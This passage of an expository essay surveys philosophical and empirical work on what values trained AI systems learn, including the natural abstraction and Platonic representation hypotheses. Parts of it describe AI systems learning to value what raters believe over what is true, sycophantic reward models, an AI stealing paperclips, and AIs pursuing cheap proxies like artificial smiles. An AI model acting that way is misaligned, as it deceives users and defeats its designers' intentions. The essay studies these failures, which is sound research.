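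Pober also disagrees with Arpaly and Schroeder about where in the brain desires are. The brain computes both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the system that computes received reward, which roughly corresponds to the reward function. Pober identifies them with the system that computes expected reward, which is closer to the learned value function. In one of his examples, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs until she tries them and loves the taste. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along.

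The difference matters when the learner assigns credit to the wrong concept. Addicts' reward systems keep predicting more reward from a drug than it delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder regard this as a faulty prediction, separate from the addict's desires, and conclude that addiction can reduce moral responsibility. By the same reasoning, an AI that overvalued smiles would be mistaken about what it wanted, whereas on Pober's theory it would want smiles. Pober's theory is more useful for predicting what the AI will do, since the learned value function scores the AI's plans. His theory also fits *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, in which Byrnes compares a learner of this kind to an agent with desires plus "a little demon that manipulates the desires of that agent".

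### Goals that come from training

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Patrick Butlin addresses the more basic question of when a trained system has goals at all. He argues that this depends on how the system came to behave as it does. Its learning must use information about how its outputs affect its later inputs, and must promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes.

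The image classifier AlexNet has the function of classifying images but no goal, because during training it received the correct label for each picture and its answers didn't affect which picture came next. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from changes in the score, does have goals. Butlin also considers a network that learns to copy a reward-trained system's every move from examples of the right move in each situation. He concludes that the copy has no goals, although it would behave identically. A reward-trained system keeps its goals even if engineers stop its learning. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word has no goals.

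Butlin judges a reward-trained system's success by its total reward. By that standard, the CoinRun agent failed at its own goal when it ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues instead described it as competently pursuing a different goal, because they judged it by what it did in the new levels. Butlin's account explains why an agent's behavior can count as a success or a failure, but it doesn't settle whether a learned value refers to smiles or happiness if the two always occurred together.

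### Three gaps

There are three different gaps between a history of rewards and what a designer wanted:

- **From rewards to values.** Many value functions fit the same rewards.
- **From concepts to the world.** Even if the value function is known exactly, it may be unclear what its concepts refer to.
- **From words to intentions.** The designer may have no settled view of what should count as happiness.

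Inspecting the trained system can reveal what it values when the reward alone leaves this open. In the linear example, the two weights show how the learner divided value between "smile" and "happiness". Deep networks are harder to interpret, but the cheese channels that Mini and colleagues found in their maze-solving network show that it is sometimes possible.

The same inspection doesn't settle what the channels refer to. Their activity could represent cheese, a yellow patch of a certain shape, or the place where reward arrives. More tests, such as adding a yellow object that isn't cheese, could separate some of these possibilities. But on teleological theories, content also depends on history, which may not be evident from the current weights. The extreme case is Swampman, an exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance in a swamp. He talks just as Davidson would,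 but he has no evolutionary or personal past, so on these theories his brain states aren't about anything. Many people find this conclusion absurd, but Dretske defended it by imagining a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a copy of his old car, except that the "fuel gauge" doesn't move. He argued that nobody can call the gauge broken, because nobody designed it to do anything.

An AI's designers could avoid the lack of history by keeping a full record of its training, but even that might not be enough. Millikan and Neander can agree about how the frog's visual system works and evolved, and still disagree about whether its signal means food. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus is that none of the proposed solutions is convincing. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* is less pessimistic. It describes meeting three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University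 who considered the whole project a failure, and argues that the project had made important progress without solving every problem.

Inspecting the AI can't reveal what the designer intended either. Yudkowsky points out that the correct way to classify smiles depends on the preferences of the person who wants the classifier, not on the training data. In his example, someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but Hibbard wouldn't want a powerful AI to fill the world with paintings of her.

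*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) describes a machine that has the goal of enlarging its paperclip collection and decides to steal paperclips. This is a valid interpretation of the goal, but not one its makers approve of. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that rules can be vague as written, and that even well-written rules can be interpreted inconsistently when applied. Training an AI to obey such rules passes the ambiguity on to the AI.

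A designer who wants an AI to value happiness may never have decided whether happiness includes contentment from a drug or a comforting lie. Studying her own mind might not help. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, points out that people value things in many different ways, and asks which of these an AI should learn from. For example, someone may enjoy gossip but wish they didn't.

### If only behavior matters

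A designer might reply that she doesn't care what the AI's concepts refer to, as long as it does the right things. If two interpretations agree about every situation the AI could face, choosing between them makes no practical difference. For example, every three-sided figure has three angles, so nobody needs to know which property a triangle-collecting AI values. The same may be true of rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. Daniel Dennett likewise sees nothing wrong with leaving the meaning of the frog's signal unsettled. Papineau agrees, but only for creatures without separate beliefs and desires. This may not include a brain-like AI, because its world model and separate value function would be close to separate beliefs and desires.

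The reply works well against Quine's example but less well against Goodman's, since "green" and "grue" apply to different things after the chosen date. The designer also can't observe the AI's future behavior, so she has to predict it, and saying what the AI values is one way to do that. An AI that values happiness should lose interest in a smile once it learns that the smile was forced, while an AI that values smiles should not.

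A complete list of the AI's future actions would also leave Kripke's question unanswered, because it wouldn't mark any of them as mistakes. The standard for what counts as a mistake has to come from the designer's intention, however vague. The reply also ignores the difference between Butlin's reward-trained system and its exact copy. That is acceptable for predicting what a system will do, but not for deciding whether it has goals of its own.

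The AI may also ask what its concepts refer to, and the answer could change its behavior. If it discovers that "happiness" has covered both pleasure and satisfaction with life, it has to decide which of them it was pursuing, or whether to keep pursuing both. Even a designer who knew every weight in its current value function might be unable to predict that decision, because it would depend on reasoning the AI hasn't done yet.

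## Whether learners arrive at human concepts by default

A designer's job would be easier if AIs had the same concepts as people. She could then assume that any capable AI has a concept covering roughly the cases she calls happiness, and would only have to get the AI to value it. John Wentworth thinks AIs will mostly share human concepts because the structure of the world favors some concepts over others, an idea known as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*.

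### Why different learners might find the same concepts

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that a computer simulating every molecule in a forest could predict the forest perfectly without having a concept of a tree. The simulation would contain all the information about trees, but nothing in it would mark which molecules make up a tree. In many different neural networks that learn to predict their data, though, one unit or a simple combination of units becomes active in response to trees.

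Wentworth argues that a network has to summarize because it can't keep track of every molecule. The exact positions of a tree's cells have no detectable effect on anything far away, because noise drowns out their effects, but other facts about the tree, such as its height, do matter at a distance. Wentworth calls a concept natural if it includes everything about a thing that matters far away, and if what it includes stays much the same however "far away" is defined. Any learner that has to predict well with limited memory should then find the same concepts.

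*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay by a critic, describes these concepts as fairly compact summaries of the information relevant for prediction. Which information is relevant depends on what the learner has to predict. For example, a timber company and a woodpecker need to know different things about the same tree. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review, gives formal proofs of several of Wentworth's theorems but criticizes the research program's progress and its relevance to alignment.

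Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural concept, like "tree", and that it includes information about a person's values, much as "tree" includes information about branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, would develop a simple internal representation of human values. He later said that by "human values" he had meant the things people care about, and raised his estimate to at least 85%. He was less sure that "human values" is a natural concept in its own right.

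People care about happiness, but the distance test doesn't obviously favor it over smiles. Everyone in a room can see a smile, while a person's feelings affect the others only through what the person does. A learner would need the concept of happiness mainly to predict what smiles can't predict, such as who will still be at a party in an hour.

### How similar networks are

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gave three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and simplicity bias steers networks towards the same simple solutions.

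They also showed mathematically how a network that sees only pictures and one that reads only text could end up with the same representation. Some networks learn to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. In the ideal case, the similarity that such a network assigns to two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a) and P(b) are how often each observation occurs, and P(a, b) is how often they occur together. If each occurs 1% of the time and they occur together 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 50 and the similarity is about 3.9. If they are independent, the ratio is 1 and the similarity is 0. Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share a picture or a description. The frequencies are then the same for pictures and descriptions, so both networks learn the same similarities.

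Real pictures and descriptions don't contain exactly the same information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph. Similarly, a sentence can state that a smile is forced, but a photograph may not show that.

Huh and colleagues measured how similarly real vision and language networks represent 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten other pictures that the vision network represented most similarly and the ten other captions that the language network represented most similarly. The score is the average share of those ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten captions. Better language models generally got higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten, compared with about 0.1 matches expected by chance. Huh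 and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more.

Two groups of critics have since narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that some similarity measures rise with a network's size even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two networks with 30 layers each offer 900 chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to find out how high a score luck alone could produce, then rescaled the real score:

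calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Here s is the real score and τ is a threshold that scores for shuffled captions rarely exceed. With a threshold of 0.2, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.125, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. After this correction, the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the ability of language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree about which items are close neighbors, but not about the distances between them.

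In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that vision and language networks agree closely even on nearest neighbors. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbor may be the only other car, so both networks would pick it. With millions of pictures, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbors in proportion to the collection, but that tests only for broad similarity.

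Koepke and colleagues also found that among recent language models, stronger ones no longer agree more with vision networks than weaker ones do. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) traces much of this to poor captions. With careful captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with a vision network was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the careful captions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical reasoning ability did not correlate significantly with agreement.

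| Networks compared | Items | Share of ten nearest neighbors in common |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated networks (chance) | 1,024 | About 0.01 |
| Vision and language (Huh and colleagues, highest) | 1,024 | 0.16 |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| The same two networks (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Vision and language, careful captions (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*) | 1,024 | Above 0.3 |
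| Two vision networks or two language networks (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*) | 1,024 | About 0.5 |

Researchers still disagree about how to describe what the networks share. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in each representation by the shortest possible set of connections and counted the connections two representations shared. This agreement also rose with network size, so it isn't limited to small neighborhoods, but it weakened when they required the distances to match too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and adds that nobody agrees on what the networks converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts a shared structure of meaning, because fairly simple linear maps can translate between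 representations of text, images and sound, but rejects a Platonic reality behind it.

Broad agreement between networks supports the natural abstraction hypothesis for concepts like "tree" and "car", but it is much weaker evidence that the hypothesis holds for the distinctions a designer needs to separate an intended concept from its proxy. For example, two networks might both distinguish a wedding from a funeral but disagree about which wedding guests are smiling only for the photographer.

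### Comparisons with people

Networks that agree with one another may still disagree with people. Huh and colleagues cite a study by Abdou and others that directly compared language models with people on color. The models had learned only from text, but the similarities they assigned to color words closely matched how similar the colors look to people. Larger models matched better. Huh and colleagues then worked out color similarities from which colors appear near one another in photographs, and got roughly the same arrangement of colors.

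This is an impressive result, because how similar two colors look depends partly on the human eye. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the environment alone determines the concept. People wrote the text and built the cameras to suit human vision. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

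*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) offers some further evidence that networks respond to what matters to people. Agreement between vision and language networks collapsed when the researchers changed the meaning of a picture or caption, but changing only its appearance had little effect.

Children face Quine's problem whenever an adult points at something and uses a new word, and they solve it with strong biases. Ellen Markman proposed that young children assume a new word names a whole object, so they take "rabbit" to mean the animal and not its ears. In experiments that Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published in 1988, two- and three-year-olds who learned a made-up name for an object applied it to other objects of the same shape, even if the size or texture was different. The same year, Markman and Gwyn Wachtel reported that preschoolers who heard a new word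 while seeing a familiar object beside an unfamiliar one usually took the word to name the unfamiliar one.

These biases work because the adults who use the words share them. The image networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained were biased toward color over shape, so a network could easily learn the wrong meaning from examples that would teach a child the right one. But children seem to learn part of their preference for shape from the words they already know, and a language model might learn human biases the same way.

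Learning a word doesn't give a child any particular feeling about what it names. A toddler can know what "broccoli" means and still refuse to eat it.

### "True" or "the user will believe it"

*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* uses honesty to test whether an AI that has a concept will come to value it. The essay imagines a chatbot in which one part proposes a reply, a world model predicts how the user will respond, and a value function (which the essay calls the critic) uses the world model's representations to score the reply. A person rates replies on how helpful, harmless and honest they are, and the value function learns to predict the ratings.

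Early in training, the value function may respond to something crude, such as a prediction that the user will say "great". Later it could learn to value honesty, meaning replies that match what the AI believes. The world model probably already represents any mismatch, because people often react badly to false statements, so the value function would only have to lower its score when there is one.

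The world model has to represent what the user believes as well as what is true, and it probably compares the reply with both. "The user will believe it" is about as simple as "it is true", and it predicts the ratings better. If the AI makes 100 claims and the user rewards every claim he believes, "the user will believe it" predicts all 100 ratings, while "it is true" gets the rating wrong whenever the user is mistaken.

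| Number of claims | True, according to the AI | Believed by the user | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 10 | No | No | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 5 | No | Yes | 1 |

Suppose the reward depends on a user's ratings, and the user rates ten of every 100 claims mistakenly. "True" then predicts the reward correctly for 90 of the 100 claims, and "the user will believe it" predicts it for all 100. Suppose also that each concept starts with half the value and has a learning rate of 0.1. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, each mistaken rating moves about 5% of the remaining value of "true" to "the user will believe it". The value of "true" falls from 0.5 to about 0.3 after 100 claims and to less than 0.01 after 1,000.

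Better raters slow this down but don't stop it. If they make one mistake per 100 claims instead of ten, it takes about 1,400 claims to halve the value of "true". Careless raters do less harm than misinformed ones. If the only mistakes are random wrong button presses, the user's beliefs don't predict them either, so the mistakes don't favor one concept over the other.

Wentworth's suggestion that noise could keep an AI from learning how people produced its data depends on this difference. The AI would already have a simple representation of human values and would use it to predict the feedback. The data must be good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal the rating process, and he concedes that there may be no such middle range. He put the chance of success at 10–20% if the AI starts with the right representation. Multiplying that by his original 70% gives 7–14%, which fits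 his overall estimate of about 10%.

That middle range is narrower for a highly capable AI. The essay on honesty points out that such an AI could learn a detailed psychological model of its raters, which would let it predict mistakes that look random to a weaker learner. Some chatbot reward models already favor sycophancy, which is an early sign of this problem.

According to the essay, other good qualities will probably pose the same problem. One example is the simple-sounding "what the human wants", which in the essay means what the person would like if they knew all the consequences. This is harder to compute than whether they will like the reply, and it predicts the ratings less well.

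People value honesty even though they get away with some lies. The essay, drawing on Byrnes, attributes this to the human reward function's ability to respond to thoughts. Imagining a friend's disapproval feels bad, even when the friend will almost certainly never find out. An undetected lie therefore still brings some punishment, so for people it is a separating case with roughly the right reward. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a similar reward function.

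### Does the hypothesis apply to values?

A commenter on the essay argued that natural abstraction constrains the world model much more than the value function. A world model learns to match the environment, so it reflects the environment's structure. The value function learns to match the reward signal, which has much less structure. Even a small image can carry thousands of bits of information, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one.

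The commenter granted that the hypothesis still matters indirectly, because the value function takes its inputs from the world model. If the world model contains human concepts, an AI is more likely to be able to value happiness or honesty, but no more likely to value them over smiles or belief.

In reply, another reader said that this design biases the value function towards the world model's concepts but doesn't force it to use them, so it might combine several into something no person has a word for. The reader also thought the commenter had underestimated how much information rewards can carry. A single reward carries little, but a million can carry a lot, especially if they come from an intelligent judge in a varied environment. Developers increasingly have language models judge answers against written standards, which can include ethical ones. The reader compared this to adults who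 judge their success by their own standards.

The reply is right that rewards add up, but only ratings of claims where the truth differs from what users believe help determine which of the two the value function comes to value. A more intelligent judge would help by catching more of the false claims that users believe. But the judge's remaining mistakes will probably follow a pattern, and an AI that models the judge well can learn it.

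### Apples, love and laughter

Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if AIs had all the same concepts as people. He accepts that deep concepts matter, but says more than one of them fits any given example. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution, and something people buy and sell. A learner rewarded for collecting apples could have the human versions of all three concepts and still value any one of them. Reference magnetism doesn't determine which one either, since all three are fairly natural.

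The essay on honesty raises a different worry, that some human concepts depend on human brains. It predicts that an AI will share our concept of a tree, but says love and laughter may be harder to learn for a mind without the brain circuits that produce them. It suggests that kindness, helpfulness and honor may also be less natural than they seem to us. Researchers have found features inside language models that represent recognizable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but can't yet interpret many others. The uninterpreted features may be human concepts that researchers haven't recognized, or ways of dividing up the world that people don't use.

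The color study suggests that a model can learn a concept shaped by human biology without having that biology, if enough people write about the concept. People write about love at least as much as about color, so a model that predicts human writing probably has a usable concept of love. According to the essay, such an AI may understand human concepts but might still do most of its reasoning in others. If so, the value function might learn a messy combination of patterns that works in training but produces strange results when the AI has many more options.

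### Whether imperfect values are good enough

Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop shard theory, thinks Yudkowsky greatly overestimates how alien AIs will be. Brains and current AIs both learn mostly by prediction, with some reinforcement, and AIs learn largely from human text. Pope expects this to confine AIs to a small part of the space of possible minds. In 2023 he put the chance of disaster at about 5%.

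Yudkowsky often compares training an AI to human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Pope replies that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't have come to value it, whereas an AI will have a concept of human values while its own values are forming. This is a good answer to the comparison with evolution, because credit can go only to concepts that a learner already has. It doesn't answer the honesty example, in which the AI has the right concept but the reward favors another.

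Pope also uses the example of people liking ice cream, which Yudkowsky regards as another failure of evolution. People come to like ice cream by eating it, much as Byrnes came to like his cake. Pope concludes that AI trainers shouldn't reward bad actions, though he admits this isn't easy. It is hardest when the AI lies and the trainer believes it.

Turner thinks people are better evidence than evolution. Human reward circuits are crude and human values don't match them, yet most people end up caring about others, and this has happened billions of times. He and Pope both expect AIs to acquire many values, as people do, and don't think any of those values has to match a designer's definition perfectly. The main reply comes from the essay's theory of human honesty. If people care about one another because of special circuits that respond to imagined approval, then billions of people are evidence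 about those circuits, and an AI without those circuits might turn out quite differently.

The two sides also disagree about what small errors lead to. Suppose an AI gives a value of 0.9 to happiness and 0.1 to a smile, so that a happy, smiling person is worth 1. That would be an excellent result for most training methods. Later, the AI can make 20 artificial smiling faces with the effort it takes to make one person happy. If values add up, the faces are worth 2 and the person only 1, so the AI makes faces. If each additional face is worth less than the last, as with most things people want, the AI makes a few and goes back to helping people. Pope and Turner's hopes are much more reasonable in the second case, but it isn't clear which kind of values training produces.

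Partial success might also be enough when combined with other protections. *Wentworth's scheme of alignment by default is not the only scheme* suggests that a system with roughly good values could be made safer by methods designed for systems with doubtful ones, such as limiting its side effects or keeping it open to correction. According to the essay on honesty, whether an imperfect copy of the intended values leads to catastrophe or only to some loss probably depends on the details.

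### Experiments that would favor each side

The natural abstraction hypothesis would gain a lot of support if human-like concepts appeared in learners that had little contact with human data, such as a robot that learned from its own movements and from sensors unlike human eyes and ears. If the robot's representations still matched people's on fine distinctions in a large collection of examples, the environment would be the most likely explanation. If they didn't, the similarity among today's networks would look more like a result of shared human data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions. Those models are closer to Byrnes's world model than most of the networks in these comparisons.

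Another test compares networks with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and networks share a representation of reality, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains. If a network came to resemble other networks but grew less like a brain, that would count against the idea that capable learners end up with human concepts.

Researchers could test the honesty example with a value function that reads a pretrained world model. They would train it on ratings with a known pattern of mistakes, then test it on true claims that users reject and false claims that they accept. If its scores matched the truth even with frequent mistakes in training, that would support Wentworth's argument. If they matched the users' beliefs after only a few mistakes, natural concepts alone would offer little protection. The researchers should also replace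 the patterned mistakes with the same number of random ones, which should do much less harm if Wentworth is right.

Researchers could test whether imperfect values are good enough by training agents with several values in a simulated world and then making one of the proxies the agents value very easy to produce. Pope and Turner would expect the agents to keep pursuing their other values. Yudkowsky would expect the agents to pursue the easy proxy instead, and to do so more completely as they became better at planning.
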